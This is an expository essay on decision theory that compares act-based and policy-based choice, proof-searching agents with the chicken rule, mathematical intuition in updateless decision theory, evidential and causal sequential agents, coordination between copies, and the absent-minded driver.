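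The more general environment can be much more complicated. With four observations and two actions, the doctor's method needs a table of eight entries, one for each pair of observation and action. But there are 2^4 = 16 policies, and a predictor that examines all four answers can assign a different payoff to each policy. It could reward one policy and punish the other 15 equally, in which case getting three answers right would earn no more than getting none right.

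Soares and Fallenstein explain why choosing a policy cannot do worse, judged by the prior, than choosing act by act. An agent that updates on each observation and then chooses an act is still following some policy. An agent that compares all policies considers that one too, and can adopt it if no other is better. But an agent that always updates and compares acts cannot follow a policy of paying Omega.

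### Problems in which only the policy counts

The argument requires that the payoff depend only on the agent's policy π, meaning the action its program returns for each possible observation. Two programs with the same policy must therefore get the same payoff from the world program, so we can write the payoff as V(π). All the cases above meet this condition because their world programs use only the outputs of f. Tennenholtz's game violates it, because clique and fan computed the same function but got different payoffs.

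Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem "fair" if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. They contrast this with a predictor who rewards agents for choosing whichever action comes first in the alphabet. If she rewards the rule itself, she won't give the same reward to an agent that makes the same choices by calculating utilities, so her rewards don't show which rule is better for making decisions. Newcomb's problem differs because its predictor rewards taking one box whatever the agent's reasons.

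Decision theories differ in how much of an agent's behaviour a fair problem may take into account. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Updateless decision theories*, associates updateless theories with problems in which the payoff depends on what the agent would do given any input. For a version of his earlier *timeless decision theory* that does update, the payoff may depend only on what the agent does given the inputs it actually receives. Counterfactual mugging belongs to the wider class but not the narrower one, because the payoff on heads depends on how the agent would answer on tails.

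A reader of Nesov's post tested the wider class with a second predictor, No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives money to anyone who would have refused Omega. Yudkowsky and Soares would call this unfair because it penalises an agent for its behaviour in a different problem. But if meeting Omega is one of the agent's possible observations, the payoff is still a function of the policy.

Suppose No-mega's gift is 100 and the agent meets No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Paying Omega is then worth 45(1 − p) and refusing is worth 100p. Another reader, using payoffs in the same proportion, found that paying is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 31%. The case for paying Omega therefore depends on which predictors the agent expected to meet. One commenter objected that the problem takes Omega's existence as given, while No-mega remains very unlikely even after Omega has appeared.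 Yudkowsky added that it matters whether No-mega asks what he would do if he knew about No-mega or if he didn't. These are different inputs to a program.

Even if the payoff depends only on the policy, some agents may be unable to follow the best one. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a game that punishes anyone who takes the same action as a copy of Fiona, an agent who follows functional decision theory. Two programs that return the same action always get the same result, so the game meets this condition. Yet Fiona must lose because her copy does whatever she does, while Carl, a causal agent, may win. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing her result with Carl's in a game that punishes anyone who acts like Carl. They do not know a general way to convert problems like this, so they have no precise definition of fairness.

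## What it means to suppose that the program is a particular one

To compare its options, an agent has to suppose that it takes each one in turn and work out what would happen. Decision theories disagree about how to do this, and that disagreement is separate from whether the options are acts or policies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* takes a set of options as given and presents the causal theory as one way to evaluate them.

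In Newcomb's problem, the agent observes nothing before it chooses, so its two acts are also its only two policies. The ways of evaluating them still give different results, which shows that the two questions are separate. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent initially thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty.

- *Conditioning* treats the option as evidence. Taking one box makes a full box 99% likely, so it is worth 990,000, and taking both is worth 11,000.
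- *Causal intervention* changes the act and leaves alone everything the act does not cause. The box stays 50% likely to be full, so taking one box is worth 500,000 and taking both is worth 501,000.
- *Logical consequence* asks what follows from the code of the world program if agent() returns a given number. With the infallible predictor of Slepnev's program, taking one box gives 1,000,000 and taking both gives 1,000.

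By contrast, the walker's choice of path neither affects the weather nor gives her any evidence about it beyond the forecast, so all three evaluations give the same result. She can still choose either between two paths or among four policies.

| Evaluation | The options are acts | The options are policies |
|---|---|---|
| causal intervention | causal decision theory | causal decision theory applied to whole plans |
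| conditioning | evidential decision theory | evidential decision theory applied to whole plans |
| logical consequence | Slepnev's proof-searching agent; UDT1 | UDT1.1; functional decision theory as a search over programs |

Whether the agent first updates on its observation is a further choice, which the table leaves out.

*Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) defines functional decision theory as a search through all possible policy programs for the one that yields the most utility, given a computable representation of the environment. It argues that writing environments and policies as programs makes logical dependence almost trivial to see. That is true if the environment marks every place where the policy matters, but Nesov's agent has to work without such marks.

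### Proving what follows from a choice

Under *Controlling Constant Programs*, Drahflow suggested that the agent could replace each call to agent() in the world program with a candidate answer, run the result, and return the candidate with the highest payoff. Nesov replied by pointing to world2(), a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the prediction comes from the separately written agent2(). Replacing only the calls to agent() leaves that prediction fixed, which is the mistake that made 1,001,000 seem attainable in world3().

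The agent that Slepnev described, and that Nesov built on, looks for proofs instead. Up to some fixed length, it searches for proofs of statements of the form

agent() = a ⇒ world() = u,

where ⇒ means "if … then". It then takes the statement with the largest u and returns the corresponding a. In Newcomb's problem it finds two:

- agent() = 1 ⇒ world() = 1,000,000
- agent() = 2 ⇒ world() = 1,000

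Both proofs use only the code of world(), so the agent doesn't need to examine its own code. For world2() it also needs a proof that agent2() and agent() return the same number. Once it has that proof, differences in how the predictor is written don't matter.

Nesov called a statement that justifies an action in this way a *moral argument*. One half of the moral argument in Newcomb's problem has a false premise, because agent() returns only one number. In ordinary logic, "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. Since the agent returns 1, the statement about returning 2 is true, but so is

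agent() = 2 ⇒ world() = 5,

and the same would hold for any other number. Logicians call such statements *vacuously true*. The agent therefore cannot rely on truth to tell 1,000 from 5. It relies on the fact that it can prove the first statement and not the second.

The statement about returning 1 is different, because the agent makes its premise true by acting on it, and the payoff of 1,000,000 then follows. The agent can influence the program this way even though the program's code already determines its output, because the agent's search is part of that code. Until the search ends, the agent does not know the output. As Nesov put it, the agent usually cannot infer whether a statement such as "agent() = 1" is true, but it can make the statement true or false as it likes.

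### The danger of proving the choice too early

This method would break down if the agent could work out its own choice in advance. Suppose it proved that agent() returns 1 and still had time to search. It could then prove that agent() does not return 2, and from that it could prove

agent() = 2 ⇒ world() = 1,000,000,000,

since anything follows from a false premise. It would pick this statement for its large payoff and return 2, contradicting what it had just proved. If the agent's formal system proves only truths, no such early proof can exist. A commenter added that the agent might prove its action right at the length limit, when it has no room left to extend the proof. Someone reasoning in a stronger system could also prove what the agent will do.

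The agent cannot follow the same argument to predict that it will return 1. The argument concludes that the agent's two statements are the only ones it can prove, and this assumes that the agent's formal system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

A misleading proof can also do harm without producing any contradiction. Suppose the agent acts on the first pair of statements it finds, and the pair is

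agent() = 1 ⇒ world() = 0, and agent() = 2 ⇒ world() = 1,000.

The agent returns 2 and gets 1,000. The first statement is now vacuously true and the second is also true, so the system has proved nothing false. Self-reference makes such a proof possible. *Löb's theorem* states that if a formal system can prove "if L is provable, then L is true", it can prove L itself. Let L be both statements together. If the agent would find L first whenever L is provable, then the provability of L leads it to return 2, which makes L true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove L, and the agent settles for 1,000.

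The safeguard discussed under Nesov's post is the *chicken rule*. If the agent ever proves that it will not perform some action, it performs that action at once. The name refers to the game in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), which credits the basic idea to Nesov and Slepnev together, makes the rule the first step of an exact algorithm. Here S is a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers:

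1. If S proves that agent() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a number u such that S proves agent() = a ⇒ world() = u. If there is none for some action, give up.
3. Return the action with the largest u.

The agent also has a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that determines whether any program will ever stop. A program that searches for a proof stops exactly when a proof exists, so the agent can use the oracle to find out what S proves. The search no longer needs a length limit, which Slepnev had considered an arbitrary constant.

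Now suppose S proved that agent() = 1 ⇒ world() = 0. From the code of Newcomb's problem, S also proves that agent() = 1 ⇒ world() = 1,000,000, so it proves that agent() does not return 1. The first step would then make the agent return 1, and S would have proved something false. If S is *sound*, meaning that it proves only truths, it cannot prove the misleading statement. The agent therefore finds only the two intended payoffs and takes one box, without the first step ever being triggered.

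S cannot prove all of this about itself, because the argument relies on S being sound. The second step also restricts the algorithm to problems in which every action has a provable payoff. In the comments, Slepnev declined to call the algorithm optimal when some actions have no provable payoff, which he said often happens in games between players in asymmetrical positions.

### Supposing a whole program

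Nothing in the method requires the output to be a number. If agent() returns a program, as in Nesov's "single conditional choice", the statements become

agent() = f ⇒ world() = u,

where "= f" means that the returned program gives the same answers as f. The walker has one such statement for each of her four policies, for example "follow the forecast ⇒ world() = 8.4". She can prove all four from the world program alone. Exactly one premise is true, and the other three statements are vacuous. No premise mentions a forecast that she has heard, so she can prove them before she turns on the radio and they remain valid afterwards.

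Statements about single answers are harder to prove. In the version where the walker's agent receives the forecast as an input, suppose that agent("good") returns "high". The world program then returns 8.4 if agent("bad") returns "low" and 7.2 if it returns "high". To prove that world() returns either number, the agent would have to know its answer to a forecast it is not currently considering, and so reason about its own code. Supposing that the whole program is a particular one avoids this problem because it specifies the answers to both forecasts.

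### The mathematical intuition function

Most worlds are too complicated for proofs of this kind. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory instead uses what Dai called a *mathematical intuition* to assign probabilities to the consequences. In McAllister's notation, the agent cares about a list of world programs P₁, P₂, and so on. An *execution history* Eᵢ is a record of how program Pᵢ runs, and E is a list with one history for each program. The agent's utility function U assigns a number to every such list.

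The mathematical intuition M takes an input X, an output Y and a list of histories E. Its value M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the world programs would run as E describes if the agent were to return Y on receiving X. For each pair of X and Y, these probabilities add up to 1.

The first version of the theory, UDT1, calculates for each possible output

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over all lists E, and returns the output with the largest result. The input X is part of what the agent supposes, not evidence to update on. As the LessWrong wiki entry *updateless decision theory* puts it, this version "simply drops the observations".

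The prior probabilities of the different states then have to enter the calculation somewhere else. *Towards a New Decision Theory* allows them to be weights on the world programs. The walker could use four world programs, one for each combination of weather and forecast, each weighted by its prior probability. Her U(E) would be the weighted sum of the four payoffs, and M would cover only her uncertainty about how the programs run. Dai's more general form needs no weights, because U can rank whole lists of histories even when the value of one program's run depends on what happens in another.

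In UDT1.1, M takes a whole mapping f in place of X and Y. The agent uses the formula given earlier, EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), to rank every mapping it might be implementing. When it receives X, it returns f*(X), where f* is the highest-ranked mapping. Dai introduced this version after finding a game in which agents using the first version fail to coordinate.

The first version leaves it to M to judge how the walker's answers to the two forecasts are related. For a simpler example, suppose M assumes that she would give the same answer to both. On hearing "bad", she compares 7.2 for always going high with 6.0 for always going low, so she returns "high". She does the same on hearing "good". The assumption is correct, since her answers do match, but she gets 7.2 instead of the 8.4 she would get by following the forecast. UDT1.1 avoids this mistake because it also evaluates the mapping that follows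 the forecast.

Neither version specifies how M works. McAllister noted that M doesn't need full access to the source code of the world programs, as long as it can estimate how they would run. A proof-searching agent is roughly the special case in which M assigns probability 1 to what the agent can prove. The wiki entry quotes Nate Soares's recollection that Dai did not endorse the causal graphs of functional decision theory and hoped for a method based on conditioning under logical uncertainty. UDT1.1 therefore specifies the options and that the agent doesn't update, but leaves much of the evaluation to M.

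It is not enough for M to be accurate. A comment under *What a reduction of “could” could look like* gives this example:

```
def world():
    return 1000 if agent() == 1 else 5
```

Suppose the agent is 99% confident that if it returns 1, world() returns 1, and equally confident that if it returns 2, world() returns 5. It returns 2 and gets 5, but returning 1 would have yielded 1,000. Checking the two statements against what happened would not reveal the error, because both are true, the first vacuously, since the agent did not return 1. Another commenter, who had discussed the idea with Dai, concluded that it could not work because a proof of good behaviour would need assumptions that real mathematical intuition does not satisfy. The proof-searching agent does better in this example because it can prove that returning 1 yields 1,000, and the chicken rule prevents a sound system from proving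 any other payoff for that action.

### From a policy to an action

UDT1.1 selects a mapping, but when the agent receives an input it has to produce an action. Notation can hide the difference. If X is the set of inputs and Y the set of actions, a policy has the type X → Y, while an action is just a member of Y. Writing

UDT(x) = the f with the largest EU(f)

therefore equates an action with a function. The correct version applies the function to the input:

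UDT(x) = f*(x), where f* is the f with the largest EU(f).

Finding f* does not require the input x. McAllister pointed out that an agent that remembers f* only has to look up its answer, without calculating expected utility again.

One could also define a theory that uses the observation twice. It would update on x, find the policy g with the highest expected utility given x, and return g(x). This theory also type-checks, but after tails in counterfactual mugging, an ordinary evidential version of it would choose a policy of refusing, because updating has ruled out the branch in which Omega pays. To be updateless, an agent must therefore both choose among policies and do so without using the observation as evidence.

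### Conditioning and intervention over several steps

Everitt and colleagues work out what conditioning and causal intervention mean for an agent that acts repeatedly. In their model, a hidden state s influences both what the agent does and what it perceives. For a single action a and a resulting perception e, the two theories use

- evidential: P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)
- causal: P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) · P(s)

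with sums over the hidden states. The notation do(a) stands for an intervention that sets the action to a. The formulas differ only in the last factor. The evidential agent lets its action change its belief about the hidden state, and the causal agent does not.

For several steps, let h be the history so far, let π be the agent's policy, and let μ be its model of the environment, which includes beliefs about its own actions. The agent lives for a fixed number of steps, and V is the value of what remains. All three theories have the form

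V(h, a) = Σ (probability of e) · [u(e) + V(hae)],

where hae is the history extended by one step and its value assumes that the agent continues with π. They differ in the probability:

| Theory | Probability of the next perception e |
|---|---|
| action-evidential | μ(e given h and a) |
| policy-evidential | μ(e given h, a and the rest of π) |
| causal | μ(e given h and do(a)) |

A fourth theory, which intervenes on the whole future policy, is the same as the third. Intervening on a later action cuts that action's connection to the hidden state, so it gives no evidence about what the agent will perceive now. The causal theory therefore has only one extension.

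The first main example is the *toxoplasmosis problem*. A parasite makes people more likely to pet cats, and the agent has to decide whether to pet a kitten. Half of all agents are infected. Infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2. Petting is worth 1 and being infected is worth −10. The evidential agent conditions on its action, so the probability of infection is 80% if it pets the kitten and 20% if it doesn't. Petting is then worth −7 and not petting −2, so it leaves the kitten alone. The causal agent intervenes on its action, which leaves the probability at 50% either way. Petting is then worth −4 and not petting −5, so it pets the kitten.

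In the sequential version, the agent can first pay 4 for a doctor who removes the parasite. Otherwise, it meets a kitten with probability 0.2 if infected and 1 if healthy. Both evidential agents know they would not pet the kitten, but they use this knowledge at different times.

The action-evidential agent conditions only on skipping the doctor, which leaves the probability of infection at 50%. With probability 0.4, it is infected, meets no kitten and loses 10. Otherwise, it meets a kitten and doesn't pet it, after which the probability of infection is 1/21. The expected value of skipping the doctor is therefore 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21), or about −4.3, so the agent pays the doctor.

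The policy-evidential agent also conditions on the fact that it would not pet a kitten if it met one. That lowers the probability of infection from 50% to 11/31, about 35%, before it has met a kitten. Skipping the doctor is now worth about −3.5, so it stays at home. Under an intervention, the same plan of skipping the doctor and not petting would be worth −5, because half of the agents would still fall ill.

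The second main example is Newcomb's problem, again with two decisions. In one variation the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the values of the four main policies are:

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| look, take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| look, take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
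| don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

Policies tie at 990,000 in the policy-evidential column, but the theory recommends only the one that doesn't look. Everitt and colleagues require a policy to be *time consistent*, meaning that each act it prescribes must still be best when the agent reaches it. An agent that has looked gains 1,000 by taking both boxes, whatever it saw, so it would abandon a plan to take only one. The policy-evidential theory uses the whole policy as evidence but still lets the agent reconsider each act. For the same reason, an agent following the theory would refuse to pay in XOR blackmail only if it could bind itself before the letter arrived.

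In another variation, the agent may pay 300,000 for a contract that fines it 2,000 for taking both boxes. Both evidential agents expect to take one box anyway and decline, since 990,000 is more than 700,000. The causal agent signs if the prediction has not yet been made, because the contract can then influence it. It values signing at 700,000 and refusing at 501,000. The recommendations in all five problems are:

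| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | one box | one box | both boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | don't sign, one box | don't sign, one box | sign, one box |
| Newcomb with looking | don't look, one box | don't look, one box | indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| toxoplasmosis | don't pet | don't pet | pet |
| toxoplasmosis with a doctor | doctor, don't pet | no doctor, don't pet | doctor, pet |

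Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much utility its agent gets. They consider neither approach final because, by that standard, the causal theory does badly in the Newcomb problems and the evidential theories do badly in the toxoplasmosis problems. A philosopher who thinks taking both boxes is rational even though it leaves the agent poorer would reject the standard.

Each way of evaluating an option also needs something that the problem description may not supply. Conditioning requires every action to have a positive probability, so Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's model leaves some uncertainty about what it will do. Similarly, in proof-based evaluation, the chicken rule ensures that a sound proof system never rules out an action.

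Using causal intervention requires deciding what belongs in the hidden state. One can move uncertainty from the hidden state into the environment's randomness without changing the probability of any sequence of actions and perceptions. This doesn't change the evidential recommendations, but it can change the causal ones. If only one hidden state is possible, the causal theory agrees with the action-evidential theory. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding where to put the uncertainty.

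Their causal graphs also do not represent purely logical connections. If an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent with the same source code, the opponent defects exactly when the agent does, but neither choice causes the other. Intervening on the agent's action therefore leaves the opponent's action unchanged, so the two actions can differ, although no run of the two programs could produce that result.

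## When the same program runs more than once

Two runs of the same deterministic program return the same output if their inputs are the same, but may return different outputs if their inputs differ. Either case can mislead an agent that chooses one output at a time. If the inputs differ, the agent may be unable to work out what the other run will return. If the inputs are the same, one entry in the agent's policy determines several actions, which violates a premise of the proof that the doctor could decide after each test result.

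### Two copies with different numbers

Dai replaced UDT1 with UDT1.1 because of a game in which Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy sees only its own number and chooses A or B without contacting the other. If they choose different letters, each gets 10 dollars. If they choose the same letter, both get nothing. For an agent that cares about the total, the world program is:

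```
def world():
    return 20 if f(1) != f(2) else 0
```

There are four mappings from numbers to letters:

| On 1 | On 2 | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 |
| B | B | 0 |
| A | B | 20 |
| B | A | 20 |

Most people would quickly find an answer, such as matching 1 with A and 2 with B. Dai told readers who did so that they had missed the point. The question was whether an algorithm could find the answer only by considering how its copies' outputs are related.

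UDT1 compares single outputs, so the copy with the number 1 has to consider what its returning A would imply about the other copy. If it implies that the other copy also returns A, then by symmetry returning B implies that the other copy returns B, and both options appear to be worth nothing. If it implies that the other copy returns B, then by symmetry returning B implies that the other copy returns A, and both options appear to be worth 20. Either way, the copy is indifferent and may as well return A. But the copy with the number 2 reasons the same way and also returns A, so they get nothing.

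Under UDT1.1, each copy sets its number aside and ranks the four mappings. Two tie for first at 20. If both copies break ties the same way, for example by alphabetical order, both choose "A on 1, B on 2". Each copy then applies that mapping to its own number, so copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B.

The copies need a fixed rule for breaking the tie between the two best mappings. If each copy tossed its own coin, they would choose different mappings half the time, and then both would return A or both would return B. The average payoff would be 10, the same as for choosing letters at random.

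One reader objected that a copy already given a 1 can choose only its answer to 1. McAllister replied that one can imagine the agent storing the number in external memory, choosing a mapping, and then looking at the number. The reader was thinking of cases where the number changes what the agent wants. Suppose copy 1 will be destroyed if the letters match and copy 2 if they differ. Before looking, an agent that cares equally about both copies has no reason to prefer any mapping, since every mapping leads to exactly one copy being destroyed. After looking, a copy that wants to survive would do best to choose at random, so the other copy cannot exploit it.

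McAllister thought an agent that expected its preferences to change had even more reason to choose its mapping first. The two eventually agreed that the "input" should include only information the agent has not yet processed, and that everything else it knows belongs to its program. Dai claimed only that the remedy is straightforward when all the agents have the same source code and preferences.

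### A game without a tie

Dai's game has two equally good mappings, but a later discussion on LessWrong produced a game in which the agents need more than a rule for breaking ties. Alice and Bob, who run the same program, sit in separate rooms with two numbered buttons each. An experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. Each wins $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing if neither does.

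If the four possible pairs of instructions are equally likely, the mappings have these values for each player:

| Mapping | Expected winnings |
|---|---|
| press the button named | 500 |
| always press 1 | 175 |
| always press 2 | 175 |
| press the other button | 0 |

Obeying is the only best mapping, but a version of UDT1 that searches for proofs can still fail to find it. When Alice is told to press button 1, she looks for a proof of "if everyone told to press 1 presses 1, the payoff is 500". She has no easy proof, because Bob may have been told to press 2, and the payoff also depends on how the program responds to that instruction. The statement "if everyone presses the button they are told to press, the payoff is 500" follows directly from the rules of the game, but its premise specifies the whole mapping, so only UDT1.1 tries to prove it.

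In another game from the same discussion, each player wins 100 dollars if both press button 1, 200 if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. This game has two equilibria, one better than the other, yet UDT1 can solve it. Neither player receives an instruction, so both have the same input, and "if everyone with this input presses 2, the payoff is 200" is easy to prove. UDT1's difficulty therefore comes from handling different observations, not from choosing between equilibria.

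Another participant doubted that the instruction game requires UDT1.1. Obeying seems better unless Alice thinks that her obedience makes Bob less likely to obey. If Bob obeys with probability q whatever she does, obeying is worth 100 + 400q and disobeying is worth 100q, so she can decide without considering a whole mapping. The game's proposer accepted that UDT1 might solve it if it used a mathematical intuition instead of proofs, but thought that nobody could tell until someone formalised that intuition. The game therefore shows a clear difference between UDT1 and UDT1.1 only when both search for proofs.

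### Whether each copy can decide alone

Nesov argued that each of Dai's copies could choose only its present output, rather than a whole mapping, and treat the other copy as part of the environment. The agent's program, memories and observations together determine where in the world program its choice has an effect. There, the agent has only one letter to choose, and it has to estimate the rest of its strategy as a fact about the world.

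He thought Dai's mistake was the appeal to symmetry. Copy 1 returns only one letter. If that letter is A, the statement "copy 1 returns B" is false, and a false premise implies anything. So one can't work out what would follow from B by swapping the letters in what follows from A. A copy has to assign probabilities to both implications, and those probabilities don't have to be symmetric.

Dai replied that the two implications can have different probabilities only if something in the algorithm treats them differently, and he could find nothing in UDT1 that does. Nesov did not supply such a mechanism. He admitted that it is easy to see how an agent that has not yet observed anything controls both copies, but "far from clear" how a copy that has observed one number controls a copy that has observed the other. He still expected a local solution to exist, because the same coordination problem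 can arise between two agents that were never copies of each other.

McAllister first tried to show that UDT1 can succeed by writing down a suitable mathematical intuition M. Under this M, copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will return B whatever copy 1 does, so copy 1 returns A. Copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will return A, so it returns B. Nesov called this cheating, because a suitably chosen M can make an agent take any action, including the worst one.

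McAllister then derived the winning intuitions from conditions that do not mention the right answer:

- M is certain about what would follow from each output.
- M is accurate, so the agent gets the payoff it expects from the output it actually returns.
- M is *counterfactually accurate*. If someone reached into the computation and changed one copy's output, leaving everything else alone, the result would be what M predicts for that output.

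Copy 1 can have four different expectations about copy 2, and the conditions leave two of them:

| What copy 1 expects copy 2 to return | What happens |
|---|---|
| B in any case | copy 1 returns A, copy 2 returns B, total 20 |
| A in any case | copy 1 returns B, copy 2 returns A, total 20 |
| the opposite of copy 1's letter | fails counterfactual accuracy |
| the same letter as copy 1 | fails accuracy |

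In the third row, copy 1 is wrong about one of its options, because changing only its own letter would leave copy 2's letter unchanged. In the last row, copy 1 expects to get nothing whichever letter it returns. Suppose it returns A. Copy 2's expectations must also be counterfactually accurate, so copy 2 expects copy 1 to return A whichever letter copy 2 returns, and it returns B. The total is 20, so copy 1's expectation was wrong.

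Nesov still objected that a mathematical intuition is a general algorithm for estimating what programs do, and its designer can't choose its conclusions separately for each game. Two of the expectations meet all the conditions, so he thought neither the designer nor the agent had reason to be certain which was right. Given the problem as stated, the intuition shouldn't assign certainty to either, though a slightly higher probability for one might be enough for the copies to coordinate. McAllister answered that a designer could choose between the two with a simple rule such as alphabetical order. UDT1.1 breaks ties in a similar way, but in McAllister's proposal the designer does it before the agent runs.

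McAllister did not expect his conditions to work in every game, and in some cases they allow a poor result. The conditions make each copy treat the other's output as fixed. In one version of counterfactual mugging, Omega pays only if the agent would pay on both sides of the coin. An agent that is certain it would refuse on the other side also refuses on this one. Its expectations are accurate and counterfactually accurate, but it gets 0 instead of 90.

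Dai asked whether the approach could deal with agents that have different preferences. His example was a game in which two otherwise identical agents choose C or D. Both get 0 if they choose the same letter; otherwise, the one who chose D gets 5 and the other gets 4. Comparing whole mappings no longer determines what the agents should choose, because each wants to be the one who gets 5. Dai suspected that no reasoning about the relations between programs could determine it, since this had not been enough even for two copies with the same goal. He suggested that one might first have to specify a fair way to merge the agents' preferences.

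### The absent-minded driver

In Dai's game, the copies can act differently because they have different numbers. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced a case without any such difference in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A man sits in a bar, planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a dangerous area, which is worth 0. The second leads home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he has to spend the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

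```
def world():
    if f("intersection") == "exit":      # first intersection
        return 0
    if f("intersection") == "exit":      # second intersection
        return 4
    return 1
```

If f is deterministic, both calls return the same action, so always exiting is worth 0, always continuing is worth 1, and the line that returns 4 never runs. The last line of the hitchhiker's world program never ran for the same reason. But Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* points out that this problem has no predictor, and that the two decisions are connected only because the driver's memory is limited.

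Piccione and Rubinstein use *absentmindedness* for cases in which a single path passes through the same information set more than once. A driver who remembers every intersection may still be unable to work out that he has reached the seventeenth, so absentmindedness need not involve forgetting. They also mention an interpretation by J. R. Isbell (1957), in which the decision maker is an organisation whose agents share interests and act at different times. The organisation may give several agents the same instruction to keep its instructions simple, or because the agents cannot easily communicate.

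The driver can do better than 1 by randomising at each intersection. Suppose he continues with probability p each time. He takes the first exit with probability 1 − p, gets home with probability p(1 − p), and reaches the motel with probability p². His expected utility is

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this function, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where V is 4/3. Even a fair coin, with p = 1/2, gives a V of 1.25.

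He must toss the coin again at each intersection. If he instead draws lots in the bar to choose between the two deterministic programs, he gets the average of 0 and 1, weighted by their probabilities, which can't be more than 1. With a 2/3 chance of continuing, the two methods compare as follows:

| Method | First exit | Home | Motel | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one draw in the bar | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
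| a new draw at each intersection | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |

Treating the random draw as a parameter, as in the walker's coin toss, explains the difference:

```
def drive(place, die):
    return "exit" if die <= 2 else "continue"
```

If he rolls the die again at each intersection, the two runs can have different inputs and return different actions. If he rolls it once in the bar and carries the result with him, both runs have the same input. A new roll acts as an extra observation unrelated to the road. An observation that let him tell the intersections apart would be much better, since he could continue at the first, exit at the second, and be certain of 4.

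### Kuhn's theorem

Game theorists call a lottery over deterministic policies a *mixed strategy*. A *behavioural strategy* gives the probability of each action after each observation, and the player makes a new draw every time an observation occurs. The two are equivalent for a player with perfect recall, by Kuhn's theorem. Any strategy of either kind has a counterpart of the other kind that gives each outcome the same probability, whatever the other players do.

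To turn a behavioural strategy into a mixed one, the player draws an action for each possible observation in advance and writes down the resulting policy. This works if no observation occurs twice on the same path, because each draw is then used at most once. The absent-minded driver makes the same observation at both intersections, so the driver would have to use one draw twice.

Converting in the other direction needs more memory. At each observation, the player calculates the probability that a policy drawn from the lottery prescribes each action, counting only the policies that would have allowed the player to reach that observation. With perfect recall, the player remembers every earlier action and so knows which policies to leave out.

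A player who forgets an earlier choice can't always reproduce a random choice between policies by drawing each action independently, even if no observation occurs twice. Suppose a player first chooses L or R, forgets which, and then chooses l or r. L followed by l pays 1, R followed by r pays 2, and the other two combinations pay nothing. By tossing a coin at the start between the policies "L, l" and "R, r", the player gets 1 or 2 with equal probability. Independent draws can't achieve this, because if they can produce both "L, l" and "R, r", they can also produce the combinations that pay nothing.

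This player gains nothing by randomising, however, because "R, r" is always worth 2. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, Isbell showed that a single decision maker needs to randomise during play only if absentminded. Without absentmindedness, the expected utility of randomising at an observation is a weighted average of the expected utilities of the available actions, so choosing the best action instead never lowers it. With absentmindedness, there are always payoffs for which randomising helps. For example, the payoffs could reward only a path on which the player takes two different actions at the same information set, which is possible only by randomising.

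### Reconsidering at an intersection

Suppose first that the driver cannot randomise, and leaves the bar planning always to continue. He will pass both intersections, so when he reaches one, he thinks it equally likely to be either. Exiting now seems to be worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, while keeping to the plan is worth 1. He is tempted to exit, even though his preferences haven't changed and he knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection. But if he exits on this reasoning, he would have done the same at the first intersection, so this must be the first one, where exiting is worth 0. That gives him a reason to continue, but if he plans to continue, exiting seems better again.

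Piccione and Rubinstein saw a conflict here between two principles. The first is that someone who has made the best plan need not reconsider it unless they get new information or their preferences change. The second is that people should always maximise expected utility given their present beliefs.

Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose he plans to continue with probability 2/3. Over many trips, he would reach the second intersection two thirds as often as the first, so he gives a probability of 3/5 to being at the first and 2/5 to being at the second. If he now considers a new probability p and assumes that he will also use it at any later intersection, its value is

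3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (p + 4(1 − p)).

The driver now expects a payoff of 1.6 at p = 2/3 and 1.8, the maximum, at p = 1/3, so he wants to change his plan. But a driver who always uses 1/3 gets only 1 on average, less than the 4/3 he expected in the bar.

The only plan he would never want to change in this way is to exit with probability 5/9 and continue with probability 4/9. Under this plan, he assigns probability 9/13 to being at the first intersection, and given that belief, continuing with probability 4/9 is his best choice. But the plan's expected payoff, as judged from the bar, is 32/27, or about 1.19, so it is not the best plan.

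Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that there is no inconsistency. At one intersection the driver can determine only what he does there. He should assume that the same reasoning applies at the other, but he can't change what he does at a place where he isn't. If he expects to continue at the other intersection with probability 2/3, his two acts have these values:

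- Continuing is worth 2 at the first intersection, because he then gets home with probability 1/3 and reaches the motel with probability 2/3. At the second intersection it is worth 1. The average is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.
- Exiting is worth 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second. The average is 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6.

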